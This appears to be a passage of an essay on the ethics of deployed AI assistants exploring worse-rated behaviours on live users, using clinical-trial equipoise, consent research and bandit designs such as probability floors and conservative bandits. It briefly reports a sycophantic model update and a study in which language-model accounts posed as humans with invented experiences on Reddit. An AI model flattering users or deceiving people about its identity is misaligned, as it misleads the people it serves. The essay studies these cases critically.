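The dispute resumed in August 2026. In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue that neither kind of design is the ethical default. They ask researchers to justify each choice by the value of the evidence, the avoidable harm to participants and the use of scarce resources. The paper came from a 113-person workshop in Cambridge and covers many adaptations besides changes in the odds of being assigned each treatment.

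In a published comment, the statistician Colin Begg called RAR "explicitly unethical". Six of the paper's authors, including London, replied in a rejoinder. They attribute to Begg the view that equipoise requires perfect 50/50 uncertainty across the medical community, and reject it for three reasons. A trial can be valuable even when every expert is certain, if they disagree with one another. Experts are rarely evenly split, even before a trial begins. And an even-split rule would forbid randomly assigning patients to a treatment that 40% of experts favour, although those experts may ethically prescribe it to their own patients every day.

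The third reason is persuasive when the minority is 40%, but it doesn't settle how small a minority can be before it stops counting. If two experts in 100 still recommend B, they may be careful sceptics or they may be ignoring the evidence. London accepts that somebody has to set this threshold, and points out that every version of equipoise has the same problem.

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, argues that trials should begin when expert opinion is roughly evenly divided and end once a consensus forms, because this yields the most useful information per patient. A trial that starts with 95% of experts on one side may therefore be permissible but still a poor use of its patients. Kimmelman also co-wrote the 2015 criticism of RAR and the 2026 paper with Baas.

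### Three kinds of worse behaviour

None of these writers discusses exploration by chatbots, so their principles have to be extended somewhat to cover it. The results depend heavily on why a behaviour counts as worse. The medicine assistant could have three lower-rated behaviours: the questioning reply, which pharmacists disagree about; an older version of the assistant, which gives correct advice but is slower and wordier; and a reply that declares any two common medicines safe together without checking for interactions.

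The questioning reply is the easiest to justify. If some pharmacists would ask questions first and others would answer at once, both replies are admissible, and London's argument allows the system to choose between them with any probabilities. The questioning reply has a slightly lower approval rate, but that gives pharmacists almost no evidence about which reply does less harm, so they remain divided even though the system favours one.

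Freedman's further requirement still applies, and a system can fail it by exploring too little. If the assistant rarely uses the questioning reply and records only users' ratings, it could run for years without changing any pharmacist's mind. Its few uses of that reply would be hard to justify as research, even though they affect few people. A larger study that followed up on harm would be easier to justify ethically. Freedman made a similar complaint about trials so artificial that their results can't guide ordinary practice.

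The older version of the assistant is a harder case, because everyone agrees that the new one is better. Concern for welfare, read literally, forbids giving the older version to anyone who could have the new one. The ban on impermissible gambles doesn't by itself rule this out, because it applies only to options that would be wrong to give outright. A month earlier, the developer gave every user the older version, and it may still offer that version on a cheaper plan. Few people would call either wrong. If giving everyone the older version is permissible, it is hard to see why giving it to a random 3% of users would be a forbidden gamble.

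Equal regard is the more serious obstacle. Two people ask the same question, and one gets a poorer answer solely so that the developer can learn something. London can say that every participant in a medical trial receives what some expert thinks best for them, but nobody could say that of the user who gets the poorer answer.

The statistician Paul Meier suggested a different justification. He thought that most people would give up "a modest expected gain" to help others learn something valuable, just as they accept small risks for convenience. Freedman rejected this kind of proposal as a counsel of desperation. He doubted that enough patients, especially very ill ones, would be so generous, and thought many doctors would refuse to take part. Those doubts are much weaker when the sacrifice is reading a wordier answer.

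Meier's reasoning can therefore justify using the older version, but only if the loss is modest. In the running example with success rates of 90% and 85%, each use of the worse behaviour adds a one-in-20 chance of failure. That seems acceptable in return for useful evidence if failure means that the user has to ask again, but Meier's reasoning doesn't cover cases where failure means that the user takes the wrong dose. The justification also depends on the value of the evidence, so it no longer holds if nobody plans to use the results.

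The assistant can't permissibly try the reply that calls every combination safe. No competent pharmacist would endorse that reply, so giving it outright would be wrong, and the ban on impermissible gambles also rules out giving it with any probability, however small. Freedman likewise ruled out trials of laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, despite political pressure to run them. At odds of one in 10,000, about 100 of the assistant's next million users would receive the reply, and under the principle, benefits to later users can't offset that wrong.

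Someone who asks about a dangerous combination and gets a bad answer is in as much danger if they were picked at random as if the developer had chosen them by name. A developer might object that a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer is smaller than many risks people accept every day, but those odds apply only before anyone is picked. If an overseer needs to know how such an answer performs, tests or replays can show it without giving the answer to anyone.

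This prohibition should cover only behaviours that no informed expert could recommend for that person, given what is known. It shouldn't cover every behaviour that sometimes causes harm. The direct reply and the questioning reply may each harm someone occasionally, and pharmacists could reasonably disagree about which does so less often.

The words "for that person" matter because a behaviour can be admissible for most users but inadmissible for a few. Suppose pharmacists disagree about the direct reply in general but agree that it is dangerous for people with kidney disease. The system would then have to avoid giving that reply to anyone it knew had the disease, so its records would contain no evidence about the direct reply in that group.

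### When the experts already agree

Once pharmacists agree that the direct reply is better, clinical equipoise between the two replies ends, and Kimmelman's account implies that the comparison should stop. An overseer might still want to continue for several reasons, some of which amount to claims that the disagreement hasn't really ended.

Experts may agree only about the outcome that the system measured. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, cite the philosopher Fred Gifford's distinction between asking which treatment more often produces a given result and asking which is better for the patients. They think equipoise should concern the second question. Experts could agree that a flattering assistant gets higher ratings and still disagree about whether it leaves people better off after six months. The comparison may then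 continue, but only if the developer starts measuring the outcome they disagree about.

Drift is a similar reason to reopen a comparison. In cancer trials that keep adding drugs and have no planned end, the standard treatment may change and make the comparison group out of date. Heynemann and colleagues discuss such trials and ask who should check that equipoise still exists each time researchers add a drug. Similarly, if pharmacists rejected the questioning reply when users typed on phones, and most people then began speaking to the assistant, which makes questions easier to answer, experts might reasonably disagree again. But something may always have changed, and if that possibility were enough, no consensus could ever end a comparison. An overseer should be able to name the change and explain why it could reverse the old result.

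Even when everyone agrees that a behaviour is worse for today's user, an overseer may also want to know how much worse it is, or whether tests still predict how it performs in live use. People may still disagree about a decision, such as whether to keep the behaviour as a fallback.

Kimmelman uses a broader form of equipoise that covers decisions of this kind. Experts may disagree about whether a cancer drug in an early trial deserves further development, although almost none of them would yet prescribe it. But he adds that patients in such a trial aren't denied the standard treatment. Live exploration, by contrast, usually replaces the best available answer with another one. Disagreement about the fallback therefore shows that the evidence has value, but not that users may be given worse answers to obtain it. To justify that, the overseer would need the argument from small losses, which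 could cover the older, wordier assistant but not a dangerous reply.

### How far the medical analogy holds

Fried derived equipoise from a doctor's duty to an individual patient, and a chatbot provider has no such relationship with its users. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, whose view Heynemann and colleagues summarise, argue that even medical researchers do not have a doctor's duty to trial participants. They ask researchers to avoid excessive risks and to make sure participants understand that they have volunteered for an experiment rather than personal care. This standard would give developers more freedom over which behaviours to try, but only with users who know they are part of an experiment, and someone asking an assistant about medicines normally expects its best answer.

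London would not exempt developers either. He bases the limits on what free and equal people owe one another, rather than on the special duties of doctors, and applies them to research in economics, psychology and public health as well as medicine. This seems the better starting point for AI, because bad advice harms a user whatever the adviser's profession. But a principle this general also covers trivial cases. Taken literally, concern for welfare would forbid recommending a slightly less suitable film, which suggests that developers need a threshold below which a loss doesn't count.

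The same assistant may suggest a film and answer a question about a child's fever within an hour. A model version that is slightly worse overall might give dangerously worse advice about the fever, even if its worse film suggestions do no harm. In a trial, patients have the same disease, so an ethics committee can assess the treatments for that disease once. A developer would have to decide which behaviours are admissible for each type of request, because an average over all requests would hide the cases that matter most.

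London's argument also relies on the fact that if researchers stop a trial early, patients still receive A or B, depending on which doctor they see. The trial therefore adds little exposure to either. But a company can remove a behaviour for all its users at once, so continued exploration exposes people who would otherwise have been spared. The comparison is closer if other companies' assistants still use the behaviour, because a user's choice of app then works much like a patient's choice of doctor.

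The hardest part of the analogy to apply is the expert community. Pharmacists can judge advice about medicines because they have training, shared evidence and a profession that disciplines incompetence. No comparable group exists to judge how warm an assistant should be or when it should contradict someone. Psychologists, safety researchers and users could all claim relevant knowledge. The developer's staff know the system best, but they have an interest in the answer.

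OpenAI's sycophantic update shows how unclear this can be. By London's test, the expert testers' doubts before release might have counted as one side of a reasonable disagreement, in which case a limited comparison on live users would have been permissible. After OpenAI withdrew the update, bringing it back for a small share of users to learn more would have been much harder to defend, because the people best placed to judge it had rejected it.

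Even medical experts can reach different conclusions in different countries. The British trial of ECMO would have looked unethical to anyone who counted only American opinion. A developer that chooses its own panel of experts could prolong a disagreement by including a few sceptics, or end it by leaving them out. Naming outside experts before the results come in would make both harder.

Finally, medical opinion changes over years, but no panel of experts could keep up with a developer that updates its model as often as Cursor does. Experts could instead decide in advance which types of behaviour, such as asking a question before giving medical advice, are admissible for which requests. Their decisions would apply to later versions of the model only while those versions still behaved as the experts had assumed.

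## Consent and the distribution of the cost

Experts can judge whether a reply is acceptable, but they can't consent to its risks on a user's behalf. In the argument from small losses, Meier assumed that most people would take a slightly worse answer to help others learn something. A developer could find out whether this is true by asking users, provided the users understood what they were agreeing to.

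### What a user would need to know

Suppose the medicine assistant gives the questioning reply to a random 3% of people who ask about combining two medicines. A notice could tell them that about three answers in 100 use a style that users rate slightly lower, that the people who get it are chosen at random, and that the developer wants to learn how often each style leads to harm. It could also say that anyone may opt out and keep using the assistant. Most people could read this in half a minute and make a real choice.

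The notice is simple because the odds and the behaviour are fixed. According to Sim, people in a trial with adaptive odds would have to understand much more. They would need to know that they may still get the treatment that is doing worse so far, that the results are provisional and may be reversed in the final analysis, and that people who join early get odds based on very little data. Sim also thinks researchers should keep everyone informed as the odds change, including people already in the trial, because results strong enough to change the odds are strong enough to report.

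A system that follows Thompson's rule may change its odds of trying each behaviour many times a day, and nobody would read a notice for every change. A developer could instead promise limits, such as a published list of the behaviours the system may try and a maximum share of each person's requests on which it may try them. A single notice would then stay true as long as the odds stayed within those limits.

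Telling users about an experiment in advance can also spoil it. If the assistant labelled an answer as experimental, the user might ignore its questions, and the overseer would learn how people react to the label rather than to the answer. In such cases, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to participants afterwards. That may be enough if the answer was only wordy, but it is too late for someone who has already taken both medicines.

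Another option is to select the 3% at random first and ask only them for consent. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a public survey in which most people found it ethically acceptable for trials to ask for consent after randomisation. The survey's scenarios involved a common food supplement, so the results may not apply to anything riskier.

### Mistaking chance for personal advice

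People who agree to a trial often believe that the researchers will choose the treatment that suits them best. This belief, called the therapeutic misconception, can persist even after a clear explanation of random assignment. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* surveyed adolescent men who have sex with men about joining trials that would randomly assign them an HIV-prevention pill or injection. Sixty percent believed the researcher would assign them according to what was best for their health.

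Sim argues that adaptive odds probably strengthen this belief. Patients who hear that the odds depend on patients' results may conclude that the odds are tailored to their own condition, when they depend only on averages. Patients assigned to the leading treatment may also take this as proof that it is best.

Users of an AI assistant may make the same mistake, perhaps more readily, because much of what it writes depends on the user. If it asks about long-term illness, the user may reasonably think that something in their message raised a concern. Nothing in the reply would show that the decision to ask was random.

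In *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a hypothetical study when its description stated that experts did not know which treatment was better. A developer that admits it doesn't know which reply is safer may therefore get fewer volunteers than one that stays vague, even though the admission is what makes the experiment defensible.

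### Do people object to experiments as such?

Low participation would be less troubling if people's objections were confused. Meyer (2015) argues that they often are, and that a test without consent can be more ethical than choosing one option by intuition and imposing it on everyone. By this reasoning, users of an assistant that always replies directly never consented to that policy either.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent infections. The director decided either to print the precautions on every doctor's badge, to put up posters, or to assign patients at random to one or the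 other. The badge scored 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, but fewer than 1% made that complaint about imposing a single policy. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

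In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) challenge the statistics with an example about desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%. An experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60%, although nobody minds experiments. Meyer and colleagues' figures for seven scenarios show how much this could explain:

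| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | A and B added | Object to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Poverty alleviation | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
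| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

In six of the seven, if hardly anyone objected to both policies, no more people objected to the test than objected to at least one of the policies. Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings to estimate each person's less favoured policy, and found that it scored 3.44 on average, against 3.48 for the experiment. They did not re-analyse the hospital and drug scenarios, which they criticise for other reasons. For instance, only the director who runs the experiment appears to know of two life-saving reminders and withhold one. In *Critical Condition*, the same three researchers found that people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent.

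To settle the statistical point, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people each rate both policies and the test. On average, 24% objected to the test while objecting to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But 37% ranked the test best of the three. In the autonomous vehicle scenario, the closest to AI, people on average rated the test above their less favoured policy.

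Later work has not ended the dispute. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found experiment aversion only when they copied an original study exactly. The other six studies changed the wording, questions and countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these studies changed so much at once that nobody can tell what made the effect disappear, and that some of the studies' measures did show it.

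Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians during the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario and the group, between 28% and 57% rated a trial of two options below the one they liked less, and between 6% and 35% rated it above the one they liked more. Their group has also found that many people object to trials even when told that researchers will ask for consent.

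People may still choose in practice what they condemn in a survey. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of one sample called a randomised test the most moral option. In another sample, each person's choice had some chance of deciding what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose the test. But some participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data, and the test would be run on other people.

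A sizeable minority seems to dislike experiments in themselves, though its size depends on the case and the wording. This research offers little support for exploring with a behaviour that already looks worse. Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people found about equally acceptable, and they accept that it is reasonable to object when one option is known to be inferior. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people will judge a system that explores largely by the worst behaviour it might give them.

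People could resolve the inconsistency that Meyer describes either by worrying less about experiments or by expecting notice when a company makes an untested change for everyone. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached all ChatGPT users at once, while a small experiment would have exposed far fewer.

### Two experiments without consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 words they wrote.

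The paper counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, points out that few people read such policies, and even a careful reader could not have learned from this one that Facebook might hide friends' good news as an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to the hiding itself and would have objected just as much if Facebook had done it to everyone. Either way, people objected even though the measured effect on each person was tiny, so a small average loss doesn't by itself make an experiment acceptable to the people in it.

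In the second case, in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, and some claimed invented experiences, such as being a rape survivor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the age, gender and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's old posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and a university ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible.

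The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. The researchers had argued that asking permission would have made the study unrealistic. After the protests they decided not to publish, so the members bore the burden of a study whose results never formally appeared.

Exploration by a deployed assistant is more like the Facebook case, because the user has an account and has accepted some terms. A sentence in those terms about using data "to improve our services" would be just as weak a basis for consent. It covers reading a conversation afterwards, but users couldn't learn from it that the assistant may pass over its best answer on purpose.

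### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for some tests. Article 60 allows a company to test a high-risk AI system on people in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. The national market surveillance authority must approve a testing plan, and in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason and may ask the company to delete their personal data.

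Article 61 requires the company to tell people, before they take part, the aim of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, how to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The company must also record their consent and give them a copy. The police can test without consent if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

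These articles apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and the triage of emergency patients. They would not cover the medicine assistant, because a general chatbot isn't on the list and the assistant is already on the market. Most live exploration falls outside them simply because the system is already on the market.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, and extending real-world testing to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Anyone planning a test should check which systems the amended text covers.

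A developer could still adopt the same conditions voluntarily, but two would be hard to meet. Continuous exploration has no end date, and nobody can reverse advice about medication once the user has taken the tablets.

### Early users pay for later ones

Each person consents separately, so the burden could still fall unfairly even if everyone agreed. In most learning systems, it falls first on the earliest users.

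Donald Berry gives an example in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* in which four patients arrive one after another and each gets one of two treatments. At first, every success rate is equally likely for each treatment. Doctors choose treatments to maximise the total number of successes. The four patients' chances of success are then 50%, 58%, 58% and 61%, and Berry comments that "it is always better to delay getting a disease". Berry prints slightly lower figures for the last two patients, but the figures here follow from the stated assumptions.

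The difference can be much larger in a deployed system. In the running example with success rates of 90% and 85%, the Lai–Robbins formula implies that about 750 of the 1,129 uses of the worse behaviour fall within the first 10,000 conversations. Someone in one of those conversations has roughly a 7.5% chance of getting the worse behaviour, compared with about one in 4,800 in the last 900,000 conversations.

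The statistician Christopher Palmer saw nothing wrong with later patients in a trial faring better than earlier ones, since medical progress always means that future patients get better treatment than today's. Sim replies that investigators have to justify how their trial spreads its benefits because they decide it, whereas nobody decides when a person falls ill. Letting people choose when to join doesn't solve the problem, because some people have to go first and the sickest can't wait.

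If an overseer instead keeps the worse behaviour at a steady 3%, early and late users face the same odds. The burden also evens out among heavy users, since people who make 1,000 requests in a year would each get about 30 exploratory answers. A trial can't offer this kind of fairness, because a patient usually gets one assignment. But it doesn't help someone who asks a single question about two medicines and gets the harmful reply.

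### When one group explores for another

The presence of one group of users can change how much exploration another group has to bear. Raghavan and colleagues show this with a route-planning app and two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can take only the top bridge. Most of the other 5% can take only the bottom bridge, but one in 20 of this minority can reach both. These are the only users the app can send over either bridge.

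The app uses upper confidence bounds, so it favours options on which it has little data. When it serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the minority who have a choice over the bottom one to collect more. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority when the top bridge is faster and helps them when the bottom one is.

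Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results. In their example the gap between the bridges is 1/√T for T users, which makes it very hard to tell which is better. In the unlucky case the minority's loss grows in proportion to √T, while in the lucky case it stays below a fixed limit.

The theorem is about growth rates, and the losses in the example are small. With a million users, the routes' success rates differ by one in 1,000, and about 2,500 people have a choice of route. Even if the app sent all of them on the worse route, they would lose 2.5 successful trips in total. The harm to the minority also nearly disappears under a greedy algorithm when users' circumstances vary enough. The example is mainly useful for showing that a burden can fall on a group without anyone intending it, even when the same rule would be best for everybody.

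An overseer can deliberately concentrate the burden much more heavily. Suppose 1% of a million users have kidney disease, and the overseer wants 1,129 uses of a worse behaviour in this group and the same number among everyone else. Each person with kidney disease then has an 11% chance of receiving the worse behaviour, compared with about 0.1% for other users. If the overseer spared them, they would have to rely on advice never tested on people like them. In this case, at least, the people who bear the higher risk are also the ones who gain from the answer.

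Joh (2025) describes police departments' use of new surveillance algorithms as uncontrolled experiments on people, without the ethical safeguards of ordinary research. Police often adopt these tools in low-income communities of colour, where they lead to more stops and more surveillance. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* gives the example of biometric and payment systems tried out in refugee camps. People in these communities and camps can hardly refuse, and if the technology improves, much of the benefit may go to others.

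Bird and colleagues worry that some of the usual remedies may not work for experiments run by AI systems themselves. The bridge example suggests why. Ethics committees and consent forms deal with planned studies, but nobody planned to use the people who live near both bridges. The algorithm selected them by following a general rule. The developer would notice only by checking how often each group gets the less familiar option, which requires someone to think of the right groups beforehand.

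### Do users owe some participation?

Someone who refuses all exploration still benefits from what the system learned from others. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), Ruth Faden and colleagues argue that patients have an obligation to help health systems learn, because everyone has an interest in good care and good care depends on evidence from many people's treatment.

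In the running example, if earlier exploration raised the assistant's success rate from 85% to 90%, a person who makes 1,000 requests gains about 50 successes. Getting the worse behaviour in 3% of those requests means the same person loses 1.5 successes. Someone who accepts the gain but refuses the much smaller loss seems to be free-riding.

Faden and colleagues apply the obligation only to learning that adds little risk or burden, such as the use of medical records or some comparisons of accepted treatments. It doesn't require anyone to join a trial of a risky new device. In return, the health system must, among other things, respect patients' rights, give each patient the best care it can and reduce unjust inequalities. For the medicine assistant, the obligation extends about as far as Meier's argument from small losses.

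A company has a weaker claim on its users' help than a health system has on its patients' help. Patients benefit from better care for the rest of their lives, while an assistant's user may leave next month, and the developer may keep what it learned to itself. A developer that published its findings would have a stronger claim. People who get no benefit from a system, like many of those Joh describes, don't owe its developer any help.

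A duty to help also does not give the developer a right to take that help in secret. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations such as health systems, schools and businesses often have their own ethical obligation to test the effects of what they do, and they could meet it openly. NIH Collaboratory, a US programme that supports trials in ordinary medical care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether treatment A or treatment B is better and asking whether they would help to find out. If a behaviour has lower ratings, an honest request would also have to say that the answer will probably be slightly worse.

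## Designs that gain evidence at less cost to users

Users can more reasonably accept exploration when they lose little by it, and how much they lose depends heavily on the design. A developer can choose when and on which requests the system uses a lower-rated behaviour, and how much loss to allow in total. Every design in this section covers only behaviours that some informed expert could recommend for that user.

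### A minimum share for each behaviour

A probability floor is a minimum chance, fixed in advance, that the system uses each permitted behaviour. For example, a developer can give each conversation a 1% chance of being assigned behaviour B before it starts, and otherwise let the system follow its usual algorithm. B's chance then never falls below 1%, so analysts can reweight the records without dividing by tiny numbers.

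The table shows what different floors would do over a million conversations, with success rates of 90% for A and 85% for B:

| Floor for B | Uses of B | Successes lost | 95% margin on B's success rate | Harm rates that a clean record rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | ±2.2 points | above 1 in 333 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | ±0.7 points | above 3 in 10,000 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 1,500 | ±0.4 points | above 1 in 10,000 |
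| 10% | 100,000 | 5,000 | ±0.2 points | above 1 in 33,000 |

A 1% floor produces nearly nine times as many uses of B as a regret-optimal system, but loses about 440 more successes. It also spreads the uses of B evenly over time, so the data on B stay current.

A fixed floor loses many more successes when a behaviour is much worse. If B succeeded only half the time, a 1% floor would lose 4,000 successes, compared with 11 for a regret-optimal system. A developer could instead set each behaviour's floor so that it loses the same number of successes. If that number were 500, the system would use the 50% behaviour 1,250 times, still far more than the 27 times a regret-optimal system would.

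Floors also add up, so with sixteen behaviours and a 1% floor for each, the best one can have at most 85% of conversations. Trials with few patients use much higher floors. Granholm and colleagues work through a design for a trial of three heart drugs in intensive care, in which each patient has at least a 25% chance of getting each drug. Even a clear leader therefore can't get more than half the patients until the trial drops one of the others.

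The main weakness of a constant floor is that it never stops. Over a billion conversations, a system with a 1% floor would use B 10 million times and lose 500,000 successes, even though overseers would have answered most of their questions about B long before the end. A developer can avoid this by lowering the floor over time or by setting a target number of uses.

### Short trials after each major change

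Another option is to use B only in trials run after each substantial change to the system. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a month and has four major updates a year. A constant 1% floor would use B 120,000 times a year and lose 6,000 successes. Four trials with 10,000 uses of B each would lose 2,000. Each trial would measure B as precisely as a month of the constant floor does, and the results would arrive soon after the update, when they are most useful.

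Large companies already run experiments this often. Lin and colleagues cite a report that Netflix conducts thousands of streaming experiments a year.

If a trial split its traffic evenly, it could collect 10,000 uses of B in about 14 hours. But people who ask about medicines on a Sunday night may differ from those who ask on a weekday morning. Spreading the trial over a week would cover both groups, and B would need only about 4% of that week's requests to reach the same total. Detecting a harm that appears slowly would require following users for longer, but not exposing more of them to B.

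Trials can miss changes that the developer didn't make. Suppose people start speaking to the assistant instead of typing, and B's success rate rises to 92%, above A's 90%. A 1% floor would usually reveal this within about four days. With quarterly trials, the average delay would be six weeks, and using A until then would lose about 30,000 successes. The constant floor loses 4,000 more successes a year than the trials, so on these numbers it is worth having if the yearly chance of such a reversal is above about 13%.

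Combining the two may be better than using either alone. A 0.1% floor between trials would lose only about 600 successes a year and would usually reveal the reversal in about six weeks. That is no faster on average than the trials, but the floor would also reveal smaller developers' mistakes, such as a broken version of B, before they needed B as a fallback.

### Capping the total loss

A floor guarantees data without limiting what users lose while the system is learning. Conservative bandits do the opposite. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the average reward of the usual behaviour and α is the permitted shortfall, the system must satisfy

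$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every round } t,$$

where μ(a_s) is the average reward of the behaviour used in round s.

This works like a running balance that must never go below zero. Suppose A is the usual behaviour and α is 1%, so the average success rate must stay at or above 89.1%. Each use of A adds 0.009 to the balance, and each use of B subtracts 0.041. The system could therefore use B in up to 18% of conversations without breaking the limit.

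The system starts with no evidence about how good B is. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats each option as being as bad as the data allow. Before using an option, it checks whether doing so could take total performance below the allowed minimum, and if so, it uses the default. In the example, it would have to use A 99 times before first trying B, because B might always fail. As evidence about B builds up, the algorithm can explore more freely.

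A simpler method would use A until the account was large enough to cover any likely loss, then explore without restriction. Wu and colleagues show that this method can multiply regret, while their algorithm adds only a fixed amount to the usual regret bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that some extra regret is unavoidable in the worst case. In simulations with a 10% limit, their algorithm eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

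The cap mainly protects early users. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that ordinary UCB explores heavily at first and can perform far worse than the baseline.

However, the cap does not keep B in use. In Wu and colleagues' proof, uses of a worse behaviour still grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. An overseer who wants continuing data on B also needs a floor on B's use. The cap and the floor are easy to combine, since a 1% floor for B uses only a small part of a 1% loss limit.

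The cap also applies to the total, so a system could offset bad medical answers with earlier good film suggestions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the situation, and compares the system with what the company's existing strategy would have achieved. That baseline is more realistic, but the method still adds up gains and losses across requests. A developer would need separate limits for medical questions and films, and another on harm if ratings don't capture it.

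Agents raise a further difficulty because their actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline behaviour may not immediately restore the performance margin that allows exploration. For example, a coding agent might try an unusual approach and leave a project in a state where its normal approach works badly. The developer would then need a way to undo the agent's changes as well as a lower limit on its average performance.

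### Low-stakes requests and volunteers

A developer could explore only where a bad answer does little damage. The assistant might ask extra questions before suggesting a film or a recipe, but never before answering a medical question. This would show how often people lose patience with extra questions about films and recipes, but not about medicines. People might be more patient about medicines because more is at stake, or less patient because they are worried. Reweighting the data can't settle this, because the system never tries the behaviour on medical requests.

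The results are more likely to apply to untested kinds of request if they are similar across many tested ones. If about 5% of people abandon the conversation whether they ask about films, recipes or travel, 5% is a reasonable first guess for medicines. If the figure ranges from 2% to 15% across those topics, the developer has little basis for guessing the figure for medicines.

Sometimes a developer can make the sensitive requests less risky. The assistant could ask its questions about medicines but include a button that skips them and gives the direct answer. Impatient users would lose a few seconds instead of leaving without advice. If about 5% pressed the button, 1,600 uses would measure the share to within about one percentage point. Losing patience is a common step towards harm, so the overseer could learn from it without waiting for harm to occur. But the button also makes it easier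 to give up on the questions, and the overseer would still need other evidence about what happens to people who leave without an answer.

Volunteers solve part of the consent problem, and they can accept more exploration than other users. If volunteers make 5% of a million requests, splitting their requests evenly provides 25,000 uses of B and loses 1,250 successes. Chance decides which volunteers get B, so the comparison is fair among volunteers. It may not hold for everyone else. If volunteers make up a share s of users, the overall harm rate is

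$$h = s\,h_{\text{volunteers}} + (1-s)\,h_{\text{others}}.$$

Even if B never harmed a volunteer, data from volunteers alone would put no limit on the second term, which covers 95% of users here. People who volunteer to test an assistant may be unusually patient with it or unusually good at spotting mistakes. An analyst can reweight the volunteers to match other users' ages or health, but can't do the same for patience because nobody recorded it.

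Overseers can partly check whether volunteers are representative by comparing how they and other users respond to A, which both groups receive. If the groups respond differently to A, they probably respond differently to B too. Similar responses are some evidence that B affects both groups alike, but don't prove it. Volunteers are therefore better for discovering unexpected failures, as in the opt-in testing phase OpenAI planned, than for estimating how often a failure would occur among all users.

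### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long needed its audits both to raise money and to provide representative data on taxpayers. Most audits target people who probably owe more tax than they reported, so they reveal little about everyone else. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, weighted to represent all taxpayers. It uses this sample to estimate the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, and to train the model it uses to choose targets for ordinary audits.

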